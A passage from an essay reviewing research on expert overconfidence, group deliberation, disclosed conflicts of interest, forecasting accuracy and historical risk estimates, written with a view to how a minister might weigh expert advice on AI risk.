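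Feedback helped more. Alpert and Raiffa showed some students their results on ten questions and urged them to spread out their extreme figures. On the next ten questions, misses fell from 39% to 23% in two groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in another. Even 9% is more than four times the correct rate. Telling everyone to widen their ranges is also a crude fix because people and questions vary a lot, as Alpert and Raiffa warned in a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025).

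The way a researcher asks the question can matter as much as training. In a 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, people who set the ends of their own 98% ranges missed the true value 34% of the time. Others gave probabilities, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people, and the ranges the researchers worked out from their answers missed only 5% of the time. Each group had only seven to nine people, and the figures in the questions may have hinted at the answers. But Haran later found a similar advantage for a method in which people spread their probabilities over a set of intervals, and the advantage remained when he changed the number of intervals and the range they covered. A minister who wants a range of dates for some AI capability would probably do better to ask for the chance that it arrives by 2028, by 2030 and so on.

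Weather forecasters show that good calibration is possible. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% and 21% of the time. Forecasters make predictions every day and learn the result the day after. But expertise alone isn't enough. When Staël von Holstein asked weather forecasters about temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead, the 98% ranges he derived from their answers missed about 30% of the time instead of 2%.

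Overconfidence also grew in a simulated factory when people predicted further ahead. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students schedule production and predict events one, two or three days away. The true values fell outside their 98% ranges 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two and 32% at three, and the students got no better over the 17 simulated days. According to the summary of a 1981 update to the review, reproduced in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), overconfidence generally grows with the difficulty of the task.

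### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman made his name by showing how often intuitive judgement fails, and Gary Klein by studying firefighters whose intuition was very good. In their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they had expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed. They argue that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

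Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same group, citing Philip Tetlock's study of experts.

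Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself. An adviser whose warnings lead to restrictions has a milder version of this problem, since she may never learn whether the model would have done any harm without the restrictions.

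Many professionals are skilled at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. An engineer who has supervised dozens of training runs may correctly sense that one is going wrong, but she has had no comparable practice at predicting how criminals will use the finished model. She may not notice where her skill stops, because an unfounded intuition feels the same as a sound one. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often comes from how consistent the evidence is, so weak but repetitive evidence can make people very sure.

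### What listeners do with confidence

An adviser who gives honest, wide ranges may lose influence to one who doesn't. Price and Stone (2004) described two financial advisers to participants, who tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme probabilities and to assume that he knew more, even though he was overconfident.

The preference for confident speakers can reverse once listeners see a mistake. In mock trials run by Tenney and colleagues (2007), people at first found confident witnesses more credible. But an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible.

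This happens only if the listener finds out about the error. When people have to pay to see an adviser's past accuracy, they seem less inclined to do so if the adviser sounds confident. A minister may wait years to learn whether a warning about a model was right, and an overconfident adviser can keep her advantage until then.

### Facts that one member knows

Committees are supposed to pool what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups do this. Psychology students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. Of the 18 groups in which every member read the full profiles, 83% chose A.

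In a second version, each member read all four of A's bad qualities but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. For B, each read all four good qualities and one bad one. The four members could have pooled what they had read to get the complete profiles, and the researchers had warned them that others in the group might have different information. Yet of the 21 groups, 24% chose A and 71% chose B. Discussion raised the share of individuals who wrongly preferred B from 61% to 75%.

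Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in a third version they arranged the facts to split each group between B and C. Only 12% of the 17 groups chose A. Every group with divided information that chose A, across all versions, had at least two members who favoured him from the start. In later experiments with similar tasks, disagreement has helped more, including in groups where nobody began with the right answer.

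People mention facts that support their own view, and a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, but repeating shared facts adds little. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They found that only the amount of unshared information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions. The structure of the meeting makes some difference, since Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups following an advocacy procedure discussed more shared and unshared information than groups that talked freely.

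On an AI panel, one member may know that a safeguard failed in testing, and another may know that a criminal group has been looking for that weakness. The chair could ask each member to write down, before the meeting, any evidence that the others probably don't have.

### Polarisation and groupthink

Discussion often pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. Stasser and Titus give an example of how this can happen without social pressure. Suppose there are seven arguments for option A and four for option B, all equally good. Each of three members knows all four arguments for B, four arguments for A that the others also know, and one more for A that the others haven't heard. Each starts with a weak preference for A, based on five arguments against four. If they share everything, each ends up with seven against four and prefers A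 more strongly.

These members have good reason to be more confident than before. But if they had only repeated arguments that everyone already knew, the same increase in confidence would have no basis. A panel could tell the two cases apart by recording members' views before and after the discussion, along with any new evidence that changed them.

In his well-known theory of groupthink, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of close-knit groups value agreement so much that they stop examining their plans. He based the theory on case histories such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and experiments have given it weak support. In a laboratory test by Flowers (1977), groups came up with more solutions when the leader encouraged open discussion, but it made little difference whether they were close-knit. Leana (1985) also found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives.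 Contrary to the theory, members of her close-knit groups held back less information than members of the others. These results give more support to having a chair speak last than to forming a committee of people who barely know each other.

### Appointed critics and real dissenters

Organisations that worry about easy agreement often appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with real disagreement in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that they believed came from other members of their group, but that Nemeth's team had written in advance. Two of these supposed members agreed with the participant on a low award. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued sincerely for a high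 award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Although the real dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical words, the devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held, without prompting the wider thinking that a real dissenter can produce. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. A real dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates, including one known to believe the assigned position. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

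Appointed critics can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked more slowly but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, a method that sets one plan against an opposing one. Nemeth measured thoughts and proposed solutions, and those results may not carry over to whether a group reaches the right verdict on a technical question. I expect a panel leaning towards release to benefit most from inviting a qualified person who thinks the model is unsafe.

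### Advisers who disclose a conflict

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment on a situation much like the Crawford–Sobel model. They assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be either advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and guessed its value.

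Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one condition advisers did too. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one of these a note in large bold type told the estimator so. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in his dissertation of the same name, gives the advisers' figures:

| How the adviser was paid | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
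|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | less than $1 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | more than $7 |

So disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, and estimators discounted the advice too little to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to mark their figures down, while others may have felt it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) supports both explanations. It also offers a remedy, since listeners adjusted better when they saw the biased advice side by side with unbiased advice.

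Listeners struggle partly because a number is hard to ignore. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the person suggesting the figure wanted an artificially high answer. The suggested figures strongly affected the students' answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. A minister who hears that a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm will probably keep their own estimate close to 2%, even after learning who pays the adviser.

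Disclosure can also create social pressure. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, reviews work in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice. A patient may worry that refusing would look like an accusation. This pressure is likely to matter less for a minister, who can turn down advice without much embarrassment.

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps somewhat or has little effect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser's deliberate lying is unrealistically obvious, whereas a doctor's bias is often unconscious. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the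 objection seems fair.

Outside the laboratory, disclosure seems to have smaller effects. Rose and colleagues (2019) found that telling patients about their doctors' financial ties made them more aware of those ties but had no effect on their stated trust or on whether they kept their appointments. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for generic drugs as well as branded ones, so it isn't clear that patients got better advice.

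Declarations of interests can still be useful, because a committee can't ask for recusal over a conflict it doesn't know about. The experiments are evidence against letting advisers declare an interest and then continue advising as before.

### Training, teams and selection

The largest test of ways to improve forecasts came from a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, gave probabilities for 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of 2011. The project paid them $150 to $250 a year regardless of accuracy.

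The researchers randomly assigned most forecasters to work alone or in teams that discussed the questions online, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers also put the first year's 60 best forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

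They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event occurs and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are the second-year averages, according to when people made the forecast:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
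|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8%, and training and teamwork together lowered it by 28%. Both reductions are improvements, and they took only a 45-minute course and a website. Overconfidence shrank but did not go away. When forecasters said soon after a question opened that an outcome was certain, they were right only about 70% of the time.

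It is harder to say why the superforecasters did so well. They were good to begin with, they worked with other good forecasters, and they made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, but the experiment can't separate these causes. Luck was not the main cause, since lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row.

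The teams' success is compatible with the case for keeping experts independent, because the scores in the table are averages for individual forecasters. Teammates who share news articles can each become more accurate while their errors become more alike, so a minister who averages the forecasts of nine teammates may gain less than the individual scores suggest. This is another reason to collect written estimates before the discussion.

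### From volunteers to senior advisers

Senior advisers know far more about AI than a student knows about the population of Canada, and they have more to lose by being wrong. I still expect them to be overconfident about catastrophes, because they have had no practice with feedback, and the evidence from weather forecasters suggests that such practice matters most. The experiments don't show how overconfident the advisers would be. In the 1975 study, changing how the questions were asked lowered the miss rate from 34% to 5%, so a figure such as 46% applies to particular people answering a particular kind of question.

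The group experiments involved strangers who met once. Members of a standing committee learn who knows what and can request documents, which should bring more hidden facts into the discussion. But an adviser from an AI company may be under contract not to mention a failed test, a restriction the students did not face when discussing a candidate's good qualities. Reputation could also restrain a senior adviser who has declared a conflict, but only if someone eventually checks the advice. In the later rounds of Cain's experiment, that check came within minutes, when the students learned the value of the jar.

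Forecasting skill may carry over least well. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and its volunteers were unusual. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of them, found that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and that the more open-minded ones tended to do better. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents such contests as a way to learn who is accurate on which topics.

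The Brier score would also barely distinguish an adviser who put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% from one who put it at 0.1%. After a year without a catastrophe, their scores would differ by about 0.0002, while training and teamwork together improved scores by 0.11.

If the rare event does happen, forecasters can score badly despite good judgement. In one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as quiet months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

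## Track records of confident experts

Professionals working in their own field may behave differently from students guessing the value of a jar of coins. For several professions, researchers have collected hundreds or thousands of real judgements and checked them against what happened later. Political experts and physicists were overconfident, and the engineers who first calculated the risk of a nuclear meltdown probably were too. Weather forecasters and at least one group of intelligence analysts did much better.

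### Political experts against simple rules

Before he helped run the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people paid to understand politics and economics. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. They included officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. For a typical question, the expert gave a probability to each of three outcomes: no change, more of something (such as economic growth), or less of it.

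Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, meaning how much higher the probabilities they gave to things that happened were than those they gave to things that didn't. They were often only slightly more accurate than chance. *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage, reports that they were worse calibrated than someone who gave every answer a one-third chance, and that specialists were not significantly better than other experts at predicting events in their own region. Simple rules that predicted more of the same usually beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

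Overconfidence alone can make people who know a subject score worse than equal odds. Suppose an expert choosing among three outcomes picks the right one half the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. She always gives her favourite a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.76. Equal odds score 0.67. If she had given the same favourites 50% and the others 25% each, she would have averaged 0.63 and beaten equal odds. The economist Bryan Caplan drew much the same lesson in a 2005 post for Econlib, writing that experts could raise their credibility "if they stop overreaching".

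Tetlock also divided the experts by how they thought, using a distinction from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. In the online magazine Cato Unbound, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rules too, though not by much.

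One reason is that hedgehogs hardly changed their minds. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as far as their own earlier probabilities implied they should, and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence should have moved an expert from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have moved to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%. Experts with the highest media profiles also tended to be less accurate than obscure ones. A minister who chooses advisers because they are well known and have a clear theory may therefore be choosing less accurate ones.

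Caplan admires the study but argues in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that it is unfair to experts, because its questions were too hard for them and too easy for chimps, the study's nickname for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions that any expert would have found easy, and he gave the guesser a list of three sensible answers. This is a good objection to the claim that experts know no more than anyone else. It is a weaker defense of the hedgehogs, because foxes and the simple rules faced the same questions.

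Another defence is that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy would grow if the government passed a large stimulus. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this claim in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011). The claim matters for advisers because a minister mostly wants to know what would happen under each option. But once the minister picks one, nobody sees whether the forecasts for the others were right. The hedgehogs' defenders could be right, but they would need evidence from repeated policies or experiments to show it.

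### Error bars in physics

Physicists remeasure constants with better instruments, so later values can show whether earlier error bars were wide enough. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a newer value fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the older one, which should happen 2% of the time if the errors follow a normal curve. For 306 estimates of particle properties, it happened 7% of the time. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the figure ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%, according to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias.

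Some of the errors came from a single bad input. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using drops of oil. His result was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Physicists' measurements could also agree and still be wrong. Six measurements of one property of particle decay made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

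Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. For fundamental constants, 22% of pairs of measurements differed by more than two standard uncertainties, when about 4.6% should have. Bailey's data make it unlikely that a preference among journals for surprising results mainly explains the gap, as one commenter on Overcoming Bias had suggested it might. When many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results, 35% of pairs differed by more than two standard uncertainties.

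A more plausible cause is that researchers allow for the errors they know about and miss the rest. For the first five years of the LEP collider near Geneva, nobody realised that current leaking from a nearby railway was changing its magnetic field. Checks by other teams help less than one might hope. Bailey found that physics measurements agree more when they are published around the same time, which suggests that shared methods or expectations pull them towards the same answer.

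Experience did help in one case. The six national laboratories that had worked most on physical standards, such as those for mass and length, had far fewer extreme disagreements when measuring them. The same six did much worse at chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. A minister might therefore trust a laboratory's error bars on a familiar measurement but ask for wider ones on a new kind of test.

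Experts were more overconfident in their forecasts than in their measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe a model fitted to past errors in which about a quarter of physical and environmental measurements and almost half of projections of population and energy use miss by more than two stated standard deviations, compared with 5% under a normal distribution. The energy data included nearly 400 US government projections of demand in 1990. Those made in 1987 were more accurate than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so they were just as overconfident. The government had not said what probability its ranges covered, so the researchers assumed 68%, which is fairly lenient.

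Very wide error bars make surprises unlikely, but they also make a measurement less informative. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this a dilemma between safety and precision. An adviser on AI faces the same dilemma, because a range as wide as "between 0% and 90%" will seldom be useful, even though it will rarely be wrong.

### How often reactor cores melt

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, estimated the chance of an accident that had not yet happened in the reactors it covered. Norman Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which trace what could follow a fault such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. They then combined failure rates for the parts and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of operating one reactor.

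Failure rates are easy to combine only when the failures are independent. Suppose two safety valves each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both valves fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each valve's failures have a shared cause, such as a fire that burns the cables to both, both fail about once in 900 attempts. A reactor has thousands of parts, and a small mistake about shared causes can change the estimate for just two of them tenfold.

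When the study came out, the commission said in a press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, and the commission asked a group of critics, defenders and newcomers under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated" because of thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of failures with shared causes. They could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. They also found the calculations too hard to follow for outside experts to review them properly.

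In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) said that it no longer considered WASH-1400's overall risk estimate reliable and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. About ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits such findings with restoring the study's reputation. The engineers were apparently better at ranking the sources of risk than at estimating the total risk.

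Defenders of the study argued that it had, if anything, exaggerated the danger. A report by the contractor Science Applications, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, estimated that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high. It also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too narrow, and so agreed with Lewis that the study was overconfident. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) was less critical of the bounds, reporting that they were perhaps understated but not necessarily by much.

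Nuclear reactors have run long enough to estimate accident rates from experience, though people disagree about which accidents to count. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear risk, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one per 1,300. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gets one per 1,900, but warns that many of the melts happened early or in experimental reactors. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one per 3,704. The industry's World Nuclear Association, in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, lists only two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in over 20,000 reactor-years. It leaves out Three Mile Island, where the containment building held.

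The choice strongly affects the verdict on WASH-1400. Rose and Sweeting's rate is equivalent to four melts in about 14,800 reactor-years. If the true rate were WASH-1400's one in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the chance of four or more melts in that time would be only about 0.7%. If the record is instead two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of two or more is 26%, and the WASH-1400 estimate looks consistent with the record.

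Neither comparison is quite fair. WASH-1400 covered American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Fukushima's three core meltdowns had one cause, so they are closer to one accident than to three. But that cause was an earthquake and tsunami, and WASH-1400 had treated earthquakes as a negligible part of the risk, which Lewis's group had found unconvincing. People also disagree about whether reactors have become safer. Visualizing Energy points to improvements after each major accident, while Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning in the accident record. They had to use accident lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish one.

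The observed rate for the world's reactors is probably somewhat higher than the 1975 estimate, and there is much stronger evidence that the original range was too narrow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later studies gave wider ranges, and one reported 90% ranges in which the top figure was 10 to 100 times the bottom one.

### Forecasters with good records

Weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, are well calibrated about temperature and the chance of rain. A 1993 study cited by Hammitt and Shlyakhter found that doctors' estimates of whether their patients will survive are also reasonably well calibrated. Doctors don't routinely state such chances as numbers, but they see many similar patients and usually learn what happened to them.

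Intelligence analysts seem to have a much harder job, closer to that of Tetlock's experts. But David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't.

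Many of the analysts' questions took months to settle, so they did not get the daily feedback that weather forecasters get. But they were accountable to their readers. Managers could challenge a forecast before it went into a report, and officials could remember it afterwards. By contrast, Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so a bad forecast did not damage their public reputations. Accountability would also explain why the analysts were most underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most for policy. Such underconfidence can be harmful, because a minister who hears 75% when the evidence supports 90% may prepare too little.

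The Canadian figures are good evidence that experts on politics don't have to be overconfident, but the two studies don't prove that analysts are better forecasters than professors. Tetlock picked hard questions, whereas the analysts wrote about what their readers needed to know, and some of that was easy. The Canadian figures also come from one organisation, whose managers cared about clear probabilities.

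Many advisers never give anyone the chance to check their track records. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, argues that nobody can know whether a given group of analysts is more like Tetlock's experts or the weather forecasters unless the analysts state their confidence and someone compares it with events. Experts often resist giving numbers, partly because they think a number would look more precise than their knowledge is. Even some weather forecasters would prefer to leave numbers out.

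### The chance that the argument is wrong

Records of this kind can't directly test a claim that something has a one in a billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a claim really gives the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is:

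P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

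To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but under one statistical model, the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Even hospital staff, who know that lives depend on them, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

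It can help to examine an expert's theory, model and calculation separately. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Checking his arithmetic would not have caught this failure of theory. One safety analysis for a particle collider on Long Island needed about 30 steps to show that the machine would not turn the planet into an exotic form of matter. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a real gap in the safety argument, but after closing it they still concluded that the risk was tiny.

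The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders we have very little idea what it is. A reasonable starting point is the risk one would have estimated without the report, which for a reactor could be based on the accident record. If there was a 10% chance that WASH-1400's argument was flawed, and the risk in that case was Rose and Sweeting's one in 3,704, the combined estimate would be about one in 14,000 instead of one in 20,000. This change is fairly small because the original figure was not extremely low.

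For a hazard with no record, the risk given a flaw has to come from judgement about whether there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen. The total depends heavily on that judgement. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example would be about two in a billion. So the formula gives a minister a strong reason to distrust "one in a billion", but it does not show that one in a million is right.

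Some critics object that the argument would make even dropping a pencil seem dangerous, since nobody can completely rule out that it will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own correction. Even with a 90% chance that the correction was mistaken, the estimate in the example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

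A better response is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did something like this when they argued that such black holes would decay, and then showed from the survival of dense stars that even stable ones would not be dangerous. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of risks below one in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No realistic number of independent arguments could support a figure like that, because the chance that they share a mistake is far larger. Ord and colleagues also suggest having a team of devil's advocates try to demonstrate the risk, followed by rounds of mutual criticism.

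The correction is most relevant to AI when a company claims that the chance of a catastrophe from its model is negligible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities worried experts give are already "very far from tiny". A small chance of error barely changes such probabilities. The correction can also lower an estimate. If an adviser is 99% sure of disaster, but there is a 20% chance that her argument is flawed and the risk of disaster would then be 5%, the minister should put the chance at about 80%.

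## Case histories from war and nuclear policy

Historians have to read the letters and minutes behind particular decisions to explain why a government followed one expert and ignored another, because counting how often experts were right doesn't explain it. Three decisions from war and nuclear policy left unusually good records, partly because the people involved went on arguing about them for decades.

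### Lindemann, Tizard and the bombing of German cities

From 1935 a small committee of scientists secretly advised the British government on how to stop enemy bombers. Its chairman, Sir Henry Tizard, backed radar. Another member, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, wanted priority for infra-red beams and aerial mines, according to the International Churchill Society. Lindemann took his complaints to his friend Winston Churchill, who was then out of office. In *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, a letter now among Churchill's papers, Tizard objected that Churchill had attacked the committee in writing without first asking for its chairman's views. Two members resigned in protest, and the committee re-formed without Lindemann.

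C. P. Snow, a novelist and civil servant who had recruited scientists for the war effort, made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, published as *Science and Government*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable Of Government Policy, Decisions by Scientists*, he said that Churchill had nearly become air minister in the 1930s, and that Lindemann would then have taken over the committee and work on radar would have stopped. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of radar, called Snow's account "nonsense" in *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis* and said that Lindemann had supported radar all along. Snow later agreed that Lindemann may have seen radar's importance from the start, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, but still thought that Lindemann's pet projects had almost ruined it.

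When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann became his closest scientific adviser and Tizard lost most of his influence. On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a minute about bombing Germany. He wrote that in German raids on Britain, each ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless. He estimated that a British bomber could drop about 40 tons before the enemy shot it down, and that factories would deliver about 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. If half their bombs hit the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 people, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes. Lindemann saw "little doubt" that this would break the people's spirit.

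The multiplication is correct. Half of 10,000 × 40 tons is 200,000 tons, which at his ratio makes 20 to 40 million people homeless. He wrongly assumed that no bomb would land on a house that an earlier bomb had already destroyed. But if the bombs fell at random, between about 60% and 84% of the inhabitants would still have lost their homes, so this mistake does not invalidate his argument.

Lindemann's inference that losing homes would break morale was much weaker. He cited signs of strain in Hull. Nine days later, Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, the scientists who had surveyed Hull and Birmingham, issued their final report, which found no evidence that morale had broken down in either city. They guessed that it would take raids about five times as heavy as any so far to bring a town's life and work to a complete halt, a number they had left blank in earlier drafts.

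Tizard mostly attacked the earlier steps. He expected fewer bombers, and pointed out that if every one of them flew until the enemy shot it down, Britain would end the period with no larger a force than it had at the start. He also thought crews would have more trouble finding their targets. The last row of this table applies Lindemann's ratio to both men's figures:

| Up to mid-1943 | Lindemann | Tizard |
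|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons of bombs carried to Germany | 400,000 | 200,000 |
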